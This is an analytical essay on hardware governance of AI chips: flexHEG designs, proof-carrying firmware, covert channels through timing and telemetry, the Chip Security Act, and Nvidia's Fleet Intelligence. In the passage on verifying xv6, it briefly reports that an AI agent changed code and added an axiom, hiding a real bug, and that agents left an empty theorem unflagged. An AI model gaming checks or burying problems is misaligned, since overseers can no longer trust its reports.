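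### A rule language too weak for spying

The authority would have more freedom if it could write new rules in a deliberately limited language. The language might offer a set of measurements, such as the number of operations or connected chips, along with arithmetic, comparisons, "if", "and" and "or". It would have no network commands and no open-ended loops. A permanent interpreter on the chip would run the rules, and before accepting a rule a permanent checker would label every value in it as private or releasable:

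- Anything calculated from a private value is private.
- Anything set inside an "if" whose condition is private is also private, because someone who sees the result can work out the condition.
- Only releasable values may leave the device.
- Only the declared function D, which fixes what outsiders may learn, can turn private values into a releasable one.

Suppose a rule is "if the training data includes genetic sequences, set message to 1, otherwise set it to 0, then send message". The checker rejects it because the "if" makes the message depend on private data, even though no line copies that data into the message. It would also reject a rule that subtracts a private number from itself and sends the result, which is always zero. The checker can get round Rice's theorem only because it is allowed to reject some harmless rules like this one.

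Such a language can't express many of the rules people want. For example, Dalrymple suggests that the chip could run a second AI system that attacks the model in training, and release the model's weights only if the attacks fail. No line-by-line check could follow what the second system does. The language could instead leave that system's workings unchecked, treat all its output as private, and let the output affect only the decision to allow or block the work. An authority could then supply almost any test without gaining a way to report the details. But outsiders may still be able to see whether the chip allowed the work.

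The interpreter and checker have to be permanent, since an update to either could remove the restrictions. Any firmware underneath them has to be permanent for the same reason. The chip's rules would still change often, but an authority couldn't use them to fix a mistake in the firmware.

### Updates that carry a proof

In the 1990s the computer scientist George Necula developed proof-carrying code, a way to run a stranger's program without trusting the stranger. Applied to firmware, it would work like this:

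1. The device contains a permanent policy, for example that nothing except D may leave.
2. The authority sends new firmware with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The device works out from the firmware itself what the proof has to establish, so that nobody can attach a valid proof of something else.
4. A small proof checker goes through the proof step by step, and the device installs the firmware only if every step is valid.

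The device can require every firmware update to include a proof that it doesn't spy. Finding such a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is routine. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the device doesn't have to recognize all harmless firmware and rejects any that arrives without a proof. The device could still demand signatures, but a thief with all the signing keys would also need a valid proof to install firmware.

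Necula's early examples concerned basic safety, such as staying within an assigned area of memory. Researchers have since proved much more about real systems. The best-known of these systems is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart). It has 8,700 lines of C code and roughly 200,000 lines of proof. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the original proof effort at about 20 person-years. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that later work extended the proofs to noninterference. Noninterference is close to what an owner needs. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) describes proofs that go down to binary machine code, which matters because a device receives machine code, not the source.

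HACMS, the DARPA project behind Dalrymple's optimism about bug-free software, put seL4 and other verified software into vehicles. In one test, hackers who started with control of part of an unmanned helicopter's computer couldn't break into the rest. Heiser (2026), one of seL4's creators, makes a slightly more careful claim than Dalrymple, that the kernel is bug-free in a strong sense, subject to assumptions such as the hardware behaving as specified. The seL4 noninterference proof also doesn't cover timing, which firmware could use to send a message. Dalrymple says a lot of work remains, such as adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verifying them.

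Verifying one small kernel took twenty person-years. At that rate, a proof with every update would be far too expensive, but AI has greatly reduced the work required. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that a small AI model could prove 52 per cent of 660 selected seL4 theorems. The best earlier result, on a different selection, was 27 per cent. By October, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). The work took 102 days, including building the method from scratch. If both had worked on it every day, that would be little more than half a person-year.

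The time needed to repair a proof matters even more for updates. Any change to xv6's source code alters the compiled program and breaks many of the proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that an agent could fix them all within several hours each time. A firmware maker could probably do that for every release.

However, the xv6 proofs don't yet show that one program can't leak data to another. Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal comes closer to proving secrecy. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) proves key security properties of Signal's unmodified code, including the secrecy of the handshake that sets up a conversation. DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, though the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives only "over three million". The proofs rest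 on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine-code definitions that people have to trust, which is far less for an owner to read than the full proof but still a lot.

Keeping the guarantee processor's firmware small makes it easier to verify. Heiser explains that the effort of verifying a module grows with the square of the size of its specification, so doubling the specification would roughly quadruple the work. Splitting the code into separate modules can help, but seL4's functions depend on each other too much for that to work there.

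A valid proof can also prove the wrong thing. Near the end of the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that their crash-safety theorem was empty because it assumed that the computer got a fresh copy of its disk at every restart. The agents had noted this in a long design document but hadn't drawn attention to it. Another time, an agent that couldn't prove something changed the code and added an axiom, which hid a real bug. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) likewise warns that AI-generated proofs need further tests before people rely on them, even when a computer has checked them. A device can guard against some of these problems by fixing the theorem in advance and refusing new axioms, but if that theorem is wrong, every later proof will be worthless.

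The proof checker has to be permanent too, which is risky. In August 2026, the developers of Lean, one of the most widely used proof systems, reported flaws in its official checker. A device with that checker in permanent memory might have accepted false proofs for the rest of its life. de Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding such flaws, and that Lean now comes with four extra checkers in response. Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent under close human supervision. Another is a translation of that checker into a different programming language, so that a fault in one compiler is unlikely to affect both.

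A device could require a proof to pass two such checkers. The new one can verify Lean's entire mathematics library in about 100 seconds with eight threads. A small guarantee processor would be much slower, but it could check a quarterly update overnight. It couldn't check a new policy every ten minutes unless the proofs were very short.

### Permissions nobody can withdraw

Another kind of permanent limit protects the owner's ability to keep using the chip. Petrie and colleagues describe a baseline ruleset, a simple set of permissions that a chip falls back on when its licence or current rules expire. They compare it to a bill of rights. The ruleset might always allow any computation on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside world. The cluster could be limited to the computing power a criminal could already get from ordinary consumer chips, so allowing it would add little danger.

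The baseline could also include workloads that an authority has signed as safe, such as running a named model with its safeguards in place. If authorities signed most popular models, most chips that only run models could work without a licence. Owners would need a licence only to develop new models.

With a baseline, an owner loses less by refusing an update, though firmware could still leak information. An owner who distrusts version 13 could let version 12 expire and carry on with reduced capacity. The baseline would need its own permanent code, because otherwise the firmware that the owner distrusts would still control it.

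Petrie and Aarne see no easy way to decide how much the baseline should allow. If it allows too much, the authority can't govern much, but a very restrictive baseline is of almost no use to the owner. Mistakes would also be hard to correct, because a model that looks harmless today may turn out to be dangerous once people learn what else they can do with it, and the permission can't be revoked.

### When stopping the chip sends a message

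A device that can't send messages can still stop the chip, and if the stop depends on the owner's data, anyone who notices it learns something about that data.

Malicious firmware could do this on purpose. Suppose the owner's chips run a public chatbot and the authority is one of its customers. Once a minute, the firmware either delays the chatbot's replies by a second or leaves them alone, depending on the next bit of the owner's encryption key. The authority sends a steady stream of questions and times the answers. This leaks 1,440 bits a day, ten times what the one-bit filter allows, so the authority would have a 256-bit key in 4 hours and 16 minutes. The rule language's sealed box has the same weakness if it controls when work can proceed.

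Designers can make stops rarer and more visible. A permanent circuit could require that any stop last until the owner restarts the chip, and that the owner get a record of the rule that caused it. Someone would soon investigate a chip that stopped every few minutes. But one stop a day could still carry about ten bits if the authority could see the exact minute, since there are 1,440 minutes to choose from. Allowing stops to take effect only at midnight would reduce this to one bit a day. But waiting until midnight would be too slow for Dalrymple's emergency response, and a forbidden training run could continue for most of a day.

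Stops that don't depend on the owner's data are much safer. A licence that expires on a fixed date reveals nothing when it expires, but one that lasts for a fixed number of clock cycles reveals how heavily the owner uses the chip. An owner who asks for a new one after two weeks has used the chip at half the rate of one who asks after one week.

### Secret tests in public rules

Dalrymple has a good reason to allow confidential test data in public policies, since a developer who knows the questions in a safety test can train a model to pass it. But the owner then has to run tests they can't read.

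Suppose a public ruleset lets the chip release a newly trained model only if it scores below 50 on a confidential test of hacking skill, made up of 500 encrypted questions. An authority could write some of the questions to detect whether the model had learned from a particular stolen document, and weight the scores so that a model that recognised the document would always fail. The owner would see what looked like an ordinary failed safety test, but the authority would learn about the document once it found out the result. With twenty such tests, the authority could identify one document among about a million.

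Checking the rule's code wouldn't reveal a hidden query, because the query would be in the test data. To make this kind of surveillance harder, the authority could publish a hash of the questions beforehand, use the same questions for every owner, and reveal them after a year so that anyone could look for hidden queries. Independent examiners could also read the questions in advance. The owner should get the result first and decide whether to share it, though outsiders may be able to guess the result if the model never appears. Publishing the questions later would prevent the surveillance from staying secret forever, but limiting the number of confidential tests a chip will accept would be better.

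An authority that can stop the chips may not need tricks like these, because it can openly demand reports as a condition of letting them run, as in the example of the emailed training logs. Output filters, rule languages and proofs can't prevent this, because the owner sends the information by other means. Of the permanent limits, only a baseline ruleset helps, because an owner who can keep some chips running can more easily refuse.

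### Flaws that nobody can repair

All of these limits depend on a part of the device that can't be changed, so a fault in that part would be permanent too. In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM of iPhones from the 4S to the X. The boot ROM is the first code the phone runs, and it is permanently written into the chip at the factory. Apple could correct the fault in new chips, but not in phones it had already sold. The attack needed a cable connection and didn't survive a restart, which made it less serious. But a fault in a flexHEG's permanent layer could let every later firmware version leak data, and the owner could only fix it by buying new hardware.

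The risk depends heavily on how much the permanent layer has to do. The checkm8 fault was in code that handled USB connections, which is a complicated task. A filter that passes one bit and counts to 60 could have so few states that engineers could test them all, so Rice's theorem and the size of computer memory wouldn't matter. An interpreter with an information-flow checker is much harder to get right, and a proof checker may be harder still. This favours the filter, at least for a first generation of devices.

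Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could patch a security flaw in a fallback version without the users' cooperation. This is a serious problem for a baseline ruleset, because a flaw there might let owners do more than they should, and they would have no reason to help fix it. A flaw in the output filter hurts the owner, who would be eager to help, so the filter could be replaceable with the owner's consent. But an authority that can stop the chips could pressure the owner into consenting to a weaker filter, which would be pointless if nobody could change the filter.

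Designers can put some of the protection outside the sealed device, in a data diode or a separate gateway. The device's firmware can't alter either one, but the owner can replace it if it is faulty. An external gateway can't monitor the inside of the enclosure, but it can check that each outgoing certificate is true, correctly signed and on time. An owner with both an internal filter and an external gateway would be exposed only if both failed.

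### Verification without forced updates

Petrie and colleagues' preferred fallback is a device that only verifies and never forces an update. It is less ambitious than any of these constructions, but it removes a large part of the problem. If the chip can't block work, nobody can threaten the owner with a stoppage or use one to send a message. The guarantee processor must have no physical means of blocking or delaying work, or new firmware could restore that ability. The guarantee also needs to cover only the versions the owner chooses to install, not everything the signers might approve.

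*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes the result as a kind of ratchet. Owners will install an update only if it gives them something they want, so in practice the rules can only become more permissive. This is roughly what Dalrymple wanted from irreversible restrictions, without a formal language or a definition of phoning home. But it also rules out adding restrictions when a new danger appears, and nobody can make owners install a security fix.

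The same report argues that agreements between rival states might be more stable if they rely on verification rather than an enforced ruleset. With verification, if one side cheats, the other can respond at once, because its own chips aren't locked. Under an enforced ruleset, a state that secretly found a way around the rules could refuse to sign any changes, leaving its rivals bound by the existing rules.

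It goes too far, though, in saying that verification would allow only deliberate disclosure and that users could always know what they were verifying. Those claims fail if the original firmware, or an update the owner installs, is malicious. Voluntary updates give the owner time to look for malicious code, and an output filter limits the damage if they miss it.

Owners would still face some pressure to update. An authority could announce that it no longer accepts certificates from version 12, perhaps because of a real flaw. The owner would then have to install version 13 or find another way to prove compliance, and might face fines or lose customers in the meantime. But the chips would keep running while the owner had someone examine the new code.

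## How do current proposals for AI chips measure up?

The controls closest to widespread use on AI chips have none of these permanent limits. They are mostly ways to find smuggled chips, and many existing chips could run them after a software or firmware update. This makes them cheap and quick to introduce, but it also means the owner's protection depends on whoever writes the next update.

### The dispute over the H20

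At the end of July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator complained of "serious security issues" and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

Nvidia replied in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denied that its chips contained any of these things and said they never would. The company argued that hackers and hostile governments would exploit any built-in control, and that a kill switch would be a flaw the user could never remove. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the Clipper chip, whose escrow system had undermined users' confidence. Nvidia prefers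 optional software that monitors chips with the user's knowledge and consent.

Nvidia's post makes a reasonable argument against kill switches, but kill switches threaten the owner's ability to compute, not the secrecy of the owner's data. The argument applies less well to location checks, which the post doesn't discuss. These checks can be public and needn't be able to stop the chip.

The post also gives a suspicious owner little to check. Nvidia recommends independent validation in general but cites no outside examination of the H20's firmware. Its denial may well be true, but an owner who doubts the company needs evidence from someone else. The regulator's case was no stronger, since the statement Schneier quotes relies on remarks by American experts and includes no test results.

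Both sides could have been right. Earlier in 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, believed much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent experts agreed. A chip with a secret key, signed firmware and a network connection has most of what it needs to report its location, even if its current firmware never does so. Nvidia's promise about the future is company policy, which new management could change or a government could override.

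In early August 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said there was discussion of software or physical changes to chips to improve location tracking, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

### The Chip Security Act

Republican congressman Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with Foster among the original cosponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military.

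The committee's version would require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable", as quoted by Rehman. On 28 June, Huizenga offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. This amendment, US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), requires a mechanism only to the extent consistent with recommendations the Commerce Department will make. Commerce would therefore have a lot of freedom to decide what owners must accept.

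On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). House leaders released the package on 8 December. It includes language from the Act, according to *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on the package that week. It was not yet law as of 9 December. Negotiators had softened one of the other chip measures, and the tracking rules may also differ from Huizenga's June text.

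The June text covers data-centre AI chips that someone exports from the United States or moves within or between foreign countries. It exempts chips inside the United States, so the Malaysian cloud company would have to comply while an American competitor with the same hardware would not. It allows four kinds of mechanism:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site.
- Periodic statements by an American company, its subsidiary or another entity Commerce considers reliable, confirming that it can account for every chip. An American company or subsidiary must also show that it keeps continuous control of them.
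- Location pings, in which a trusted server times the chip's replies using secure software or firmware.
- Anything else that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

These methods would affect the owner very differently. An audit needs no new code on the chip, but it lets inspectors into the building. A company's statement might reveal little beyond a list of chips. Pings reveal more than a rough location, and they rely on firmware that the maker can change. The last category is so broad that owners can't know in advance what it would reveal.

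Rehman objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random, so a smuggler could move the evidence before inspectors arrive. Surprise visits would catch more cheating but would also make it harder for an honest owner to put away confidential work beforehand.

### What the Act would promise owners

The June text's privacy clause covers only the enhanced mechanisms, which Commerce may require after the original ones are in place. Commerce must "prioritize mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk" when it develops them. For the original mechanisms, Commerce must ask the public how organisations should share information securely, and must explain how the rules would work in countries with data-privacy laws. The text doesn't limit what a mechanism may collect or how long anyone may keep the data, and it doesn't give owners a right to read what their chips send.

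Commerce may require a report if, after reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in an allowed place. Reporting only failures could be fairly private, because the government would hear nothing about most chips. But failures might be common under a strict test, as IAPS estimated for the safest way of timing replies.

Another clause of the Act lets Commerce keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end-user, and require makers, sellers and others in the supply chain to supply that information. This goes well beyond a yes-or-no answer about whether a chip is in China. Neither the record nor the demands would necessarily be covert, since they are written into the law. But the Act doesn't fix D, the function in the noninterference promise that defines what outsiders may learn.

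Commerce may also set different requirements for different regions and parties. This is practical, since smuggling is more likely in some places than others, but it means Commerce could single out one company for a more intrusive mechanism.

The Act's supporters often cite its clause on kill switches. Under this clause, nothing in the section may be construed to "direct" the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing (restricting where a chip works), or mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. The clause makes clear that Congress isn't ordering Commerce to require these mechanisms, but it doesn't forbid them. The next few lines preserve Commerce's other enforcement powers under export-control law.

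The text also says that it doesn't direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. This spares chip makers a redesign. But most of an owner's strongest protections against later firmware updates, such as one-way links and permanent output filters, are physical, so the first location checks would probably be firmware features without them.

The rules could then change for several years. If the June timetable survived and the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the schedule would be:

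| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 27 September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule | 31 December 2027 |
| Commerce completes the first review of possible enhancements | 31 December 2028 |
| Commerce completes the last of three further yearly reviews | 31 December 2031 |
| Commerce requires enhancements identified in the last review | 31 December 2033 |

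The reviews must cover whether a proposed mechanism could introduce new vulnerabilities, which would help protect owners from accidental flaws, but they need not cover whether a malicious update could use the mechanism to spy on the owner.

### Feasible, and for whom?

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that supports the Act, argues that location checks would only confirm roughly where a chip is, and wouldn't let anyone see what models it is training or what data it processes. It says the Act doesn't permit government surveillance, and that companies already collect much more invasive information about their customers' chips. In other campaign material, it says that companies would prove where their chips were, and that air-gapped data centres could choose audits instead.

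A ping doesn't need access to the owner's work, so this description is fair for a location check that does nothing else. However, the firmware that answers the ping may run on a processor with much wider access, and a later version could use that access. Owners who dislike the data Nvidia already collects also won't be reassured that the government wants less than that.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's summary of a November interview in MIT Technology Review. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put anything in writing. Nvidia didn't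 respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

Foster's account is hearsay, but there is other evidence that the method works. Avellar and Grunewald reported running a rudimentary version on H100 chips, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia says its chips can already collect the telemetry the method needs. Nvidia has still resisted endorsing the Act. The association could reasonably reply that a test on a few chips doesn't show how well the method would work on millions of them, especially against skilled smugglers.

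Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, which would be checked before they could connect. His original 2025 proposal would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters. A licensing law would give the authority the power to stop chips from working, which the Chip Security Act's supporters say they aren't seeking.

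### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional tool to help customers keep their chips working efficiently. It now requires emerging cloud providers abroad to run the tool, and those that refuse may lose access to its chips.

The owner installs a small program, called an agent, on the computers that contain the chips. It streams readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. In its introduction to the service, NVIDIA says the agent is read-only, doesn't change the computer's configuration and collects only machine telemetry and state data. The service monitors:

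- power use and temperature
- how busy each chip is, and how much of its memory bandwidth it is using
- faults in memory, network links and other hardware
- driver, firmware and configuration details

Nvidia's free service lets owners see their chips grouped by data centre and alerts them to faults. Nvidia also collects anonymised fault data across all its customers to help predict failures.

Making the agent "read-only" protects the integrity of the owner's computers, since it can't change their settings, but does little for confidentiality, because spying only requires reading. The readings can be revealing even without access to the owner's files. Rahman and Tajdari used similar ones to detect language model training. In its introduction, NVIDIA promises monitoring in "near real time" but doesn't say how often the agent takes readings, so it is hard to know how much the company could infer.

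The agent's openness is an advantage because it allows checks that owners of the Intel Management Engine could not make. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, and owners can save sample output on their own machines to see what it collects. A careful owner could look for unexpected data and compare new versions with old ones before installing them.

But the agent runs on the host computer and depends on lower layers for its readings. Although the agent's code is open, the chip's firmware isn't, so the owner can inspect the program that forwards a power reading but not all the code that produced it.

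Closed firmware could use such readings as a covert channel. Suppose a chip reports its power draw every ten seconds, to the nearest hundredth of a watt. Malicious firmware could make the last digit even to send a 0 and odd to send a 1. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take

256 × 10 seconds = 2,560 seconds, or about 43 minutes.

If 256 chips had access to the same key, each could send one bit, and the whole key would leak in a single round of readings. The open-source agent would forward the altered digits even if it contained no malicious code. There is no evidence that Nvidia's firmware does this. But telemetry is much harder to make safe than a fixed certificate, because the owner doesn't know what the last digit of a reading should be.

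An owner could reduce the risk by rounding power readings to the nearest ten watts and checking them against a separate meter. This would be simple to add to an open-source program. But Nvidia might not accept data from a modified agent, particularly if it uses the data to look for smuggling.

Fleet Intelligence can also check the chip's firmware by attestation, but this benefits Nvidia as much as the owner. The agent sends the chip's signed measurements to an Nvidia service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily or when the owner requests it. It should reveal whether anyone has replaced Nvidia's firmware with their own, which is useful against thieves and saboteurs. But if Nvidia itself released firmware that spied on owners, the measurements would match and the chip would pass. The check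 works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, although the rest of the service also supports the older Hopper chips.

Governments could also seek the information Nvidia collects. Under the June text of the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department could require a chip's designer to supply information for the department's record of locations and users. Fleet Intelligence would be an obvious source. An owner might agree to share telemetry for maintenance, and Commerce might later obtain some of it for another purpose.

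### What the CSET study recommends

In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, the most thorough recent comparison of ways to locate chips. In it, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judged each method by its verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They favoured a centralised system of location pings, with physical inspections to investigate suspicious results.

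The study found pings more robust than other electronic ways of locating chips, inventory-management tools, video inspections, and inspections in which owners mail their chips to an official. Pings would also cost less than physical inspections and scale better to large numbers of chips. But privacy isn't one of the study's four criteria, and an owner with very sensitive data might still prefer an occasional visit from an inspector to firmware that responds to an outside server all year.

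Overall, CSET concludes that the system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost", generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. But it also finds that location checks have significant shortcomings that reduce their value and have received too little attention. These findings undercut both the trade association's suggestion that tracking may be impossible and any claim that pings alone would stop smuggling.

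The study recommends letting companies try different methods first. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, could later require the best ones. The study also recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales. That could be the bureau, the chip designers or trusted third parties. To avoid conflicts of interest, a certified third party would run the landmark servers and the servers that collect reports.

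A neutral operator would be better for the owner than Nvidia in some ways, because Nvidia, which writes the firmware, wouldn't automatically receive the results. But centralising the checks would create a single record of many companies' hardware, which an insider could misuse or a spy could steal. The operator could limit the damage by quickly deleting records of successful checks and keeping only the failures. It still wouldn't control Nvidia's firmware, so it couldn't promise that a ping was the only message leaving the chip.

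### How far flexHEG has got

FlexHEG has a much harder task. Its guarantee processor would have far more access to the owner's work than a location server or Fleet Intelligence, but the owner would get safeguards that the simpler systems lack.

It is also much further from use, and was still in research and development in April 2026. The power-draw prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention demonstrates one kind of sensor, far short of a sealed device that can check a training run and protect its owner from malicious updates. Cankaya and colleagues' network gateway, which uses some of the same ideas outside the chip, had only been simulated in software by June, though their cost estimate suggests a demonstration device would be affordable.

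The Chip Security Act probably wouldn't close this gap soon. Its first mechanisms must use techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, which rules out unfinished designs. The June text lets Commerce identify and support research into enhanced mechanisms, including ways to protect confidential intellectual property, and this could fund parts of a flexHEG. But a location check can work against smuggling without giving owners any guarantee about later firmware, so Commerce would have little reason to insist on that guarantee unless owners or foreign governments demanded it.

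The table below compares the systems from the owner's point of view. It is based on the June text of the Act and Petrie and colleagues' proposals for flexHEG.

| | Fleet Intelligence | Chip Security Act | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it sees** | Power, temperature, usage, faults, configuration and firmware measurements | For pings, the chip's identity and reply times; for audits, whatever inspectors see on site | Potentially all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip |
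| **What it sends** | A stream of readings and signed measurements to Nvidia | Signed replies to pings, or reports from auditors and companies; Commerce may record each chip's location and user | Ideally a short certificate that the owner can read first, though the proposals don't require this |
| **Who controls updates** | Nvidia controls the official agent and the chip's firmware | The chip maker controls the firmware, and Commerce decides what the mechanism must achieve | Undecided; it could be the owner, several signers or a group of states |
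| **What the owner can check** | The agent's source code and output, but not the source of the chip's firmware | Audits and company statements are visible; the Act gives no right to inspect firmware | An auditable processor and published rules, but the sealed enclosure makes physical checks difficult |
| **What binds later firmware** | Nvidia's policy, with no technical limit on what it may sign | No technical limit; the kill-switch clause doesn't forbid kill switches | Permanent limits are an aim, but probably infeasible in early devices; voluntary updates are the fallback |
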